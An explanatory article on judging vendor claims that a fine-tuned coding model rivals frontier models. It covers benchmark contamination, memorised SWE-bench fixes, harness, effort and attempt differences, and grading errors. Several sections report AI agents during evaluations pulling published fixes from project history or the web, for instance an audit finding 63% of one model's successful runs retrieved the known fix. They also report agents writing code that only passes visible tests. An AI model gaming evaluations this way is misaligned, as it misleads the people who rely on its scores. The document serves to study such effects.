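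Outsiders have to trust the vendor's description of a private benchmark. Anybody can read the tasks in a public one and rerun the test, but they can also train on the tasks, and developers optimise for whichever tests buyers look at. Public tests can also stop distinguishing between models. Cursor points out that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the gap between them is wider on broader tests. A vendor can address the weaknesses of both types of benchmark by reporting one of each, as Cognition did with its latest model.

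### SWE-2 on old tasks and new ones

Cognition trained SWE-2 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning on code. At its launch in September 2026, SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. In October, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, with harder tasks. The launch post also had scores from two versions of Terminal-Bench, which Cognition doesn't own. These are the results in percent, with a dash where Cognition's tables have no score:

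| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| Kimi K3 (base model) | 44.2 | 17.7 | 88.3 | 21.5 |
| SWE-2's gain over Kimi K3 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9 | – | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 89.9 | 57.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | – | – |

SWE-2 looks like a frontier model on the older tests but scores roughly half as high as the leaders on the newer ones. GPT-6 Astra's lead over SWE-2 on FrontierCode grew from 3.3 points to 18.9.

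SWE-2's improvement over Kimi K3 from fine-tuning looks real, because it held up when the tasks changed. SWE-2 led by 5.8 points on version 1.1 of Cognition's own benchmark and by 6.2 on version 2.0, where Kimi K3's score was 26.5 points lower and SWE-2's was 26.1 lower. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to version 1.1, the lead should have shrunk, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had no such tuning. Both versions come from Cognition and use much the same method, so training that merely suited the company's taste in code might have helped on both. But SWE-2 also gained 4.5 and 5.8 points over Kimi K3 on the two versions of Terminal-Bench, where Cognition's taste doesn't affect the score.

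SWE-2 did not stay nearly level with the frontier models, and harder tasks alone could explain much of that. For example, two models, Summit and Heron, might solve 55 and 50 of 100 tasks, including 45 easy ones that both solve. Summit has then solved ten of the 55 hard tasks and Heron five. Their scores look close only because both include the easy tasks, and a new test made up of hard tasks would show Summit solving twice as many. Scores also bunch together near the top of a scale. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, six of the seven models in Cognition's launch table scored between 88% and 93%, which left the best of them almost no room to stand out.

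Difficulty alone doesn't explain the results, because the models' order also changed. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 all overtook SWE-2, which dropped from third to sixth of eight, although some of those margins are small enough to be due to chance. The content of the test had changed too. The reference solutions in version 2.0 alter 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and Cognition added security and performance work and more conditions that a solution must meet. Kimi K3's score on these tasks was only 40% of its earlier score, while GPT-6 Astra's was 80%. The most likely explanation is that SWE-2 inherited a weakness on large, demanding tasks from its base model, and that Cognition's training added about six points without removing that weakness.

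A buyer who mostly wants small, cheap changes could therefore have relied on the September comparison. One who wanted to hand over large tasks needed the Terminal-Bench 4 row, where SWE-2 was 28.5 points behind Fable 5.1. Cognition disclosed more than most vendors do. It included that row in its launch announcement, then published a harder version of its own benchmark, on which its own model ranked lower than before. Nobody else could have produced that result, because the tasks are private.

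### How test tasks get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their solutions or close equivalents in a model's training data. The simplest form is an exact copy. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their training data. The Olmo team had been reporting scores on that test and has since corrected the error. Developers who keep their data private may well have made similar mistakes that nobody can find.

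Paraphrases are much more common and harder to remove. A training exercise may use a different story and different variable names, yet anyone who can solve it can also solve the test task. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its original training text. They found paraphrases of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. They then applied the filters developers normally use, most of which look for matching text. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the paraphrases.

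To measure how much near-duplicates of test problems raise scores, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples each. In a second run, they replaced 500 of the examples with rewritten problems from MuSR, a reasoning test. They included four near-duplicates for each of half the test's problems, about the rate they had estimated for real training data. On the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained without them. For one of the three models, part of the difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse as training continued.

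A model can be trained on tasks that come from the same process as the test. A vendor might have one team write 1,000 tasks from one set of instructions, train on 800 and test on the other 200. No test task is in the training data, but the model has learned what this team's tasks look like and what its graders accept. In an experiment with MuSR, training on half of the problems raised scores by about 20 points on both halves, while scores on a related test stayed about the same. The model was close to guessing on the related test, so that comparison is weak. The vendor's 200 tasks would be a fair test of how well its model does more work of this kind, but a much weaker test of how well it programs in general.

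The results for code are more encouraging. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP exercises, its score also rose on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Practice on near-duplicates had apparently taught it something about writing short programs. Leaked test data also doesn't always raise a score. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared contaminated and clean test data for several older models in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*. In the two larger ones, LLaMA and StarCoder, scores rose only when the training data had contained each task next to its answer. Seeing only the task or only the answer made no difference. In a small GPT-2 model, extensive fine-tuning tended to remove the effect of contamination. These models are far weaker than today's and probably memorise less, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that any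 overlap invalidates a result.

### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and advised other developers to do the same. It did so because of faulty tests and because every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

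OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the tasks and their answers and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns each, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. A separate model judged how much of each reply was new information, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task after seeing a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the problem and the fix when given only a task's ID.

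These examples prove that the models had seen the tasks, but they don't show how many points the models gained as a result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring this by disguising the code. They reworded each SWE-bench Verified issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. The software still behaved the same way, including the bug. Three models that attempted all 500 tasks scored 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points lower on the disguised versions. A fourth scored 14.4 points lower on 300 tasks that the researchers had selected for showing the strongest signs of leakage.

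Most of the drop in performance came from the new names. In one case, the model found the same fix in both versions of the project, but it took 217 steps in the disguised version and 37 in the original.

Models might score lower on disguised code because it is harder to work with. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score did not change. That is reassuring, but the model solved only 19 of the 110 before they were disguised. Losing about a quarter of its successes, as it had on the old tasks, would have meant a drop of fewer than five tasks. Some of the advantage that the disguise removed is also legitimate. A model that knows the web framework Django by heart is more useful to a team that works in Django, whether or not it has memorised the test.

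### Answers left in the test environment

A model may be able to look up a fix during the test even if it never saw the fix in training. Projects keep a history of every change, and a benchmark made from old bugs may contain the later changes, including the human fix. Looking up the fix inflates scores in the same way as contaminated training data.

The best-known recent case is IQuest-Coder, a family of models that the Chinese group IQuestLab released on 1 January 2026. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that IQuestLab first claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected 76.2%. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family Update* now gives the lower figure. The correction moved the 40-billion-parameter open model from four points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2%, to one point behind it.

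*Hodoscope* (2026) confirms that the cause was an outdated set of test environments that still contained future changes. Searches of the project history made up only 2.0% of the actions in the runs it examined, so a casual check could easily have missed them. Outside readers caught the problem because IQuestLab had published complete transcripts of its runs. A Hacker News commenter took that openness as a sign of an honest oversight, which seems right.

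An agent that searches the repository's history isn't necessarily misbehaving, since a human developer would try the same thing. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a fault in a Go package and found the original fix with a single search. To prevent this, evaluators should replace the history with a new one that contains only the faulty version. They also have to block web access, since the fix is usually online too. Independent testers already take both precautions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, describes removing all later history and blocking network access.

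These precautions can change the outcome of a comparison between a fine-tuned model and a frontier model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests that Cursor ran with and without them. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended because models remembered less of it, the precautions lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% at its highest effort setting. A model that audited the transcripts judged that 63% of Opus's successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of these losses may come from blocking access to legitimate sources, such as online documentation.

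On SWE-bench Multilingual, the order of the models changed:

| Model and effort setting | History and web open | Both sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 by 1.4 points and Opus 4.6 by 2.8 when the models had unrestricted access. When they couldn't access the answers, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 2.8 points and Opus 4.6 by 4.5. Cursor published these figures about its own product, and Jain writes that the company doesn't consider Composer's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score reliable.

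### Which model a leak helps

Leaks can favour either the fine-tuned model or the frontier model. On SWE-bench Pro, sealing the environment widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 from 12.4 points to 19.0, so the leak had favoured Composer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing it narrowed the lead from 12.0 points to 10.4, so the leak had favoured Opus.

Training data can favour either model. A vendor that fine-tunes on public code may train on test tasks that the frontier model never saw. But a frontier model has usually been trained on more data, often more recent, and may memorise it better. Memorisation can affect which of any two models scores higher when the gap is small. In the experiment with disguised code, GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the original tasks but 0.6 points lower on the disguised ones.

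Fine-tuned models also inherit whatever their base models memorised. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some test tasks, SWE-2 may have memorised them too. This would raise both models' scores, so it would have little effect on SWE-2's gain over Kimi K3, but it would still distort the comparison with Fable 5.1. A leak in the vendor's own training data would raise only SWE-2's score, which would inflate its gain over Kimi K3 as well as distort the comparison with Fable 5.1.

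### Checking whether the tasks were new

The most convincing check is to use tasks that are newer than both models. For the fine-tuned model, that means newer than the end of the vendor's own training, which may be many months after the base model's. If the vendor doesn't publish that date, the release date is a safe substitute. Both the issue and its fix have to be new, since people may discuss solutions in public for years while an issue stays open. New tasks are scarce, which is why Chen and colleagues had only 110. New tasks can also repeat old ideas, so a recent date rules out memorised answers better than it rules out near-duplicates.

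Searching for overlap can catch some of those near-duplicates, but it requires access to the training data, and matching strings of text isn't enough. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that first rewrites every task description in a standard format, then uses a quick similarity measure to discard unrelated pairs. A language model sorts the remaining pairs by how much they share. Two tasks might be identical in function, nearly identical (one asks for the largest number in a list, the other asks for its position too), or different problems that need the same reasoning. The last step removes common, trivial exercises. On 540 pairs that people had labelled, the method found 91% of the overlaps, and 93% of the pairs it flagged did overlap. An earlier method that also relied on a language model flagged no pairs incorrectly but found only 17% of the overlaps.

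The quick first pass cut the cost of checking about 170,000 candidate pairs with GPT-5 from $1,636 to $129, so cost is a poor reason for a vendor that spent far more on training to skip the check. A useful disclosure would include the search method and the number of tasks it removed. A vendor that says only that it "decontaminated" its data may have used one of the filters that miss more than 90% of duplicates.

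Outsiders without access to the training data can still look for signs that a model has seen the tasks. They can ask it to recite a fix, as OpenAI did, or disguise the code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) describes a simpler test, in which a model sees only the text of an issue, not the project, and has to name the file that contains the fault. Some models named the right file up to 76% of the time. A model can also guess the file from an informative description, so a high score is stronger evidence of memorization when the same model does clearly worse on unfamiliar projects.

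How the vendor divides its tasks between training and testing also matters. If Alder trains on 80% of its tasks and tests on a random 20%, training will already have exposed Heron to the file names, helper functions and conventions of every project in the test. Testing on repositories kept entirely out of training shows whether Heron's skill carries over to unfamiliar code. But if a company plans to have Alder fine-tune a model on the company's own repository, the better test is to train on older work in that repository and test on newer work.

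Buyers should look for a second benchmark that the vendor did not choose. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting one from the same field next to each main result. They also recommend picking one on which the model already scores well above chance, since scores on a test that is far too hard will stay flat whatever the model has learned. A test that is too easy, as Terminal-Bench 2.1 had become by the time SWE-2 launched, is no better. Buyers should pick the second benchmark before looking at any scores on it, so that they don't just settle on one whose results match the first.

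## Giving both models a fair setup

The same model can do more or less during a run depending on whether it has access to the web and the project's history, which tools and instructions it gets, how much thinking it may do, how many tries it has and what machine it works on. Even with good baselines and clean tasks, a vendor can reach the wrong conclusion if the two models worked under different conditions.

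The cleanest measurement of how setup affects scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules as it plays. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

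The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for the previous version of the model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
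|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

Raising the effort setting from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in the adapted harness. The effect of one setting can therefore depend on another, and a tester who varies only the effort in a poor harness will misjudge how much it matters.

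The setup can also change which model scores higher. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, but its table has only one score per model and no column for the harness.

### Harness, tools and context

Coding harnesses can have effects nearly as large, sometimes because of a single tool. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) describes a developer who tried to reproduce the 53.5% that Alibaba's Qwen team had published for Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro. The developer got about 28% with a harness that offered only a command line. Adding a tool that replaces one passage of a file with another raised the score to 50.7%. Without such a tool, a model has to edit files through shell commands, where one misplaced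 quotation mark can spoil a correct fix.

A harness may also suit one model and hamper another. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with many constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in the Cline harness, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. GPT-5.3-Codex came first in OpenCode, but in Cline, GPT-5.4 came first among the models that ran in both harnesses.

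Larger studies find that most changes of harness matter much less than they did in these cases. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, eight of twelve comparisons on a set of 445 tasks ruled out a difference of more than five points between two harnesses running the same model. The exceptions had specific causes. For example, Qwen3.8-27B did eight to nine points worse in OpenCode, apparently because its longest replies hit an output limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue.

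That is less reassuring for fine-tuned models than for general ones. The same study cites research in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another, while base models varied far less. A vendor that trains and tests in its own editor could therefore report a large lead that disappears elsewhere.

It can also overstate what the training achieved. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes how a developer fine-tuned the same Qwen model for particular harnesses. In OpenHands, the base model solved 22 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and the fine-tuned model solved 31, a gain of ten percentage points. But the base model solved 38 in a simpler harness called Pi. These were single runs, and the two models in OpenHands also used different compression of their weights. Still, anyone free to choose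 a harness would have solved more tasks by switching the base model to Pi than by using the model fine-tuned for OpenHands.

The system prompt is the text that a harness sends before the user's request. It may include instructions to run the tests before finishing or to leave unrelated files alone, and a model without those instructions may skip the tests or edit unrelated files. A longer prompt isn't necessarily better. Of the three harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, and their scores differed by 0.2 points on average over four models.

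Documentation and files in the context give a model facts it didn't learn in training. Withholding them can handicap a general model, as the Gleam experiments showed. In the FORM study, the larger models received documentation.

Context length limits how much of the work fits in the model's input at once. Every file it opens and every test log takes up space, and in a simple harness the run ends when the context is full. Lewis tested a small Qwen model on the same 169 tasks with three context windows. It solved 43 with about 20,000 tokens, 76 with 43,000 and 102 with 262,000. A harness that shortened old tool output raised the score at the smallest window from 43 to 72, but left it about the same at the largest, at 101. A vendor that runs a rival model with a small window may therefore be measuring how soon that model runs out of context.

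### Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code

Another 2026 claim about harnesses also concerns Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer. Sukhareva reports that an independent researcher got it to 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified inside Claude Code, compared with a published score of 79.6% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Sukhareva does not name the researcher or give the number of attempts or the rules on web access.

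Other measurements make it unlikely that the harness alone caused this. Qwen reports 77.2%. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured 76.2% in a different harness, and only 80.5% when a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tested two close relatives of this model, though not the model itself, in Claude Code without web access. On a set of tasks that excluded the hardest ones, they scored 69.7% and 78.2%, slightly below their scores in mini-SWE-agent.

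In the same study's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, and the researchers had to discard those runs. The 90.0% may have come from similar copying, from repeated attempts, or from extra tooling that the researcher built around Claude Code. The published account doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

About 77% is the better estimate until someone reproduces the 90.0% offline with one attempt per task. That is within three points of Sonnet 4.6's published score, which is remarkable for a model of this size, but it isn't a ten-point win. There is also no sign that anyone ran Sonnet 4.6 in the setup that produced the 90.0%.

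### Reasoning effort and cost

A model set to high effort writes more hidden reasoning, checks more of its work and usually takes more steps. Whether Cursor's Composer 2.5 beats its rivals depends on this setting. Cursor publishes each model's score and cost on CursorBench 3.1 at each effort level. The last column below is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
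|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, highest | 64.8% | $11.02 | $17.01 |
| GPT-5.5, highest | 64.3% | $4.37 | $6.80 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | $0.87 |
| Opus 4.7, default | 61.6% | $7.11 | $11.54 |
| GPT-5.5, default | 59.2% | $2.22 | $3.75 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 48.8% | $1.19 | $2.44 |

A buyer who wants the best result from each model should compare them at their highest settings, where Composer 2.5 is 1.6 points behind Opus 4.7 and 1.1 behind GPT-5.5. A team whose developers keep the default settings should compare the models at those, where Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 1.6 points and GPT-5.5 by 4.0. Both comparisons are accurate, so a launch page that shows only one should say which it is. Cursor notes beside its table that differences this small may not mean anything.

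The models differ much more on cost. Composer 2.5 costs a twentieth as much per task as Opus 4.7 at its highest setting and an eighth as much as GPT-5.5. At low effort, GPT-5.5 still costs twice as much as Composer and scores 14.4 points lower. For a company with a fixed budget and work like Cursor's, this is a strong case for the specialist. The case is weaker if the company would use another tool, because all these runs used Cursor's harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that both rivals scored above Composer 2.5 on an independent index when run in their makers' harnesses.

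Two models can use very different numbers of tokens at the same effort setting. At "high", GPT-5.5 used about 13,000 tokens per task on CursorBench, while Opus 4.8 used about 37,000. Epoch AI points out that some agent tools also set or adjust the effort themselves, and the tester may be unable to see or change it. Tokens and cost per task are therefore a better record of effort than the setting's name.

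The harness also affects how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Using more tokens doesn't always raise the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two Terminal-Bench results for Opus 4.5 in which the harness that used 65 times as many input tokens scored 5.7 points lower.

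### Attempts and repairs

When a model makes several attempts at a task, the meaning of its score depends on how the submitted answer is chosen. If the grader uses hidden tests to pick the best of three attempts, the score is pass@3, which customers can't reproduce because they don't have those tests. If the harness picks by running tests the model wrote, customers can get a single answer the same way, so the score describes a real product. The same distinction applies to repair, where it is reasonable for a model to run the project's existing tests and try again after a failure, but seeing failures from the hidden tests gives it part of the answer.

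ATLAS, one student's project for a single consumer graphics card, shows how unequal attempts affect a comparison. It uses the open model Qwen3-14B without further training. According to its page, *Adaptive Test-time Learning and Autonomous Specialization*, the software plans a solution, generates varied candidates, scores them, and repairs failures using tests that the model writes. With up to three candidates per problem, it scored 74.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. gu-log's *ATLAS* (2026) gives the competing score that made the result famous, 71.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

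Sonnet had one attempt at each problem, with no selection or repair. The problems also differed. ATLAS ran on 599 problems, while the rivals' scores came from another tester's run on 315. A commenter found this in the project's own notes, which describe the comparison as "not a controlled head-to-head", and quoted them in *$500 GPU outperforms Claude Sonnet on coding benchmarks*, a Hacker News discussion started by yogthos. The commenter expected Sonnet to improve a great deal with the same pipeline. That is plausible, but the project has no such test.

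ATLAS showed that a pipeline on cheap hardware can get useful answers from a small model. To support the headlines about beating Sonnet, it also needed to test either Sonnet in the same pipeline or Qwen3-14B alone with one attempt, with both models given the same problems. The notes also list DeepSeek V3.2 at 86.2% from a single attempt, for about half of ATLAS's electricity cost per task.

A fine-tuned model can appear to beat a frontier model because it was given more attempts. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that DeepSWE-32B, a fine-tuned Qwen model, scores 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 59.0% with the best of 16. The same table lists OpenAI's o3 at 58.4% without any such selection. It would be true to write that DeepSWE-32B scored higher than o3, even though it was 16 points behind with a single attempt.

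*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for single attempts and for answers chosen from many attempts. The model, which Sina Weibo fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, scored 94.3% in single attempts on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest. For the other score, it wrote 32 candidate solutions per problem, extracted five key claims from each and checked them. Answers backed by more reliable solutions got more weight, and the score rose to 97.1%. That is higher than every rival in the paper's table, but the single-attempt score is below those of Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

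VibeThinker-3B's developers used the 32-candidate method only for mathematics and science questions. The model's 80.2% on LiveCodeBench is an ordinary pass@1, averaged over eight runs, and is below Opus 4.5's 84.8% and Gemini 3 Pro's 87.4%. The other models' scores came from published reports and leaderboards. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka advises keeping the 32-candidate scores separate from the pass@1 scores, and adds that the developers did not train the model for tool use or agentic programming. Its contest scores therefore support the narrow claim that this small model does extremely well on self-contained problems.

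### Time and machine memory

Unequal time limits can distort a comparison, because a limit may stop a model that was about to finish. In the Qwen fine-tuning account, a later fine-tuned version of the model for Pi solved 36 tasks with one hour per task, while the base model solved 38 with three hours per task. The fine-tuned version tended to keep exploring until its time ran out, so with equal limits it might have solved more tasks than the base model. A slow connection to the model has a similar effect, since fewer steps fit into the same hour.

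One remedy is a time limit so generous that models rarely reach it. Terminal-Bench set the limit for every task in version 4.0 to eight hours after finding that the leading models almost never needed longer. The maintainers also require new runs for every model whenever the machine resources change, so that scores from the old and new setups aren't mixed. For a buyer who needs fixes within ten minutes, a ten-minute limit is the right test, as long as both models get it.

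Memory is easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and changed only the machine resources. The score was six points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones, which is almost as large as the gap between Opus 4.6's two Terminal-Bench scores.

As the limits rose to about three times the recommended resources, fewer runs crashed, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the model could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, and with little memory the installation crashes before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed with the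 same limited memory.

A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, and a vendor's model may have learned during training to work within the vendor's limits. The effect is smaller on lighter tasks such as SWE-bench, where Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than three points until the setups match. Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty.

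### What "same setup" can mean

People who want a fair test for both models still disagree about what that requires, as in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI then published a higher score from its own setup and argued that a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reports.

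If every model runs in the same harness, any difference in score should come from the models. Vals AI gives every model a single command-line tool for this reason. The method is easy to repeat, and no vendor can tune it for one model. But a shared harness can still favour one model over another. A bare harness may lack something a model relies on, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a vendor's own editor favours the model trained in it.

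Testing each model in its best harness gives a fairer picture of what it can do. Developers usually optimise a model for their own harness first, according to Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents*. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's Codex and 78.0% in a neutral harness at the same effort level. But the best harness is hard to find, and a vendor will spend far more time on the setup for its own model than for a rival's. Moonshot dealt with this for Kimi K3 by running its own model in its own harness and quoting each rival's best score from any harness. Sukhareva treats this as a concession, but it is fairly generous to the rivals.

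The third option is to test the product as sold, with its default settings and at its normal price. This is what a customer gets, and Epoch AI argues that measuring the frontier requires products such as Claude Code. The results are hard to reproduce because popular harnesses release new versions more than twice a day, so next month's product may behave differently. The test also provides little evidence about the model on its own, which matters if the customer plans to use the model in another tool.

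None of these setups serves every purpose, so a vendor should report results from at least two. The most useful two are a test of both models in a harness that neither was trained in and a test of both products as sold, with cost per task. If Heron beats Summit in both, Alder can say it has the better model for those tasks. If Heron wins only inside Alder's editor, Alder should limit its claim to that editor. ARC Prize now publishes both of its setups, so readers can choose the one that matches their question.

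The neutral harness also has to be properly connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an extreme case in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

*Position* (2026) recommends that leaderboards require the model, harness version, test environment and dataset version with every entry. A buyer comparing two models needs somewhat more information. If the two entries in any row of the sheet below differ, that row needs either a reason, such as "each product's default", or a new run with the difference removed.

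| Setting | What to write down | Fine-tuned model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, compression of the weights, date of the runs | | |
| Harness | Name and version; whether the model was trained in it | | |
| Tools | Command line, file editing, search, web | | |
| System prompt | Full text, or "product default" | | |
| Material supplied | Documentation, examples and files in the context | | |
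| Context | Window size, output limit, what happens when either is full | | |
| Reasoning effort | Setting, whether it is the default or the highest, tokens per task | | |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how the final answer is chosen | | |
| Repair | Which tests the model can run or see before it submits | | |
| Time | Limit per task and per command | | |
| Machine | Processors, guaranteed memory, memory at which a run is stopped | | |
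| Outside access | Web and project history, open or blocked | | |
| Lost runs | Timeouts, crashes and refusals, and how they were scored | | |
| Result | Score, cost per task, time per task | | |

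## How answers were graded

A model's score counts the answers that the grader accepted. The grader may accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, so readers need to know what it checked and how often it was mistaken.

### What a pass establishes

Suppose Alder's booking library needs a function that splits a hotel bill among guests. The request asks for shares in whole cents that are as even as possible and add up to the total. Heron's first attempt is this:

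```python
def split_bill(total, guests):
    return [total // guests] * guests
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. The code runs, and it passes the one test that Heron can see, in which three guests share 900 cents and pay 300 each. It fails a hidden test in which they share 1,000 cents, because three shares of 333 add up to 999. A second attempt charges the missing cents to the last guest:

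```python
def split_bill(total, guests):
    share, left = divmod(total, guests)
    return [share] * (guests - 1) + [share + left]
```

Three guests now pay 333, 333 and 334 cents, and the hidden test passes. But Alder's own solution charges the extra cent to the first guest, giving 334, 333 and 333, so a grader that compares outputs rejects Heron's answer. That rejection is a mistake because the request doesn't specify who pays the extra cent.

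The second attempt has a fault. When seven guests share 1,000 cents, six pay 142 and the last pays 148, which is not as even as possible. The hidden test has only three guests, so it misses this, but a person or a model reading the code might notice.

A third attempt spreads the extra cents over the first few guests and gives the same results as Alder's solution on every input. A maintainer, who helps decide what goes into a project, might still reject it because the library already has a function that divides money this way, and maintaining two would be extra work.

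| Grader | What a pass establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or interpreter | The code is valid and runs | It computes the wrong thing, as some programs in the FORM study did |
| Visible tests | It works on cases the model could see | The model wrote code for those cases only |
| Hidden tests | It works on some cases the model couldn't see | It fails on cases the tests leave out |
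| Match with a reference | The output equals one known answer | The grader rejects other correct answers |
| Model judge | Another model found no serious fault | The judge misses a fault or prefers a style |
| Maintainer | Someone responsible for the project would accept it | Reviewers miss faults and disagree on taste |

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench grade answers with hidden tests. These tests can fail correct work (a false rejection) or pass incorrect work (a false acceptance).

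### Correct answers that fail the tests

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found memorised fixes, also examined the tests. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. In 59.4% of the audited tasks, the tests or the description had faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

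The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task from a mathematics library came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

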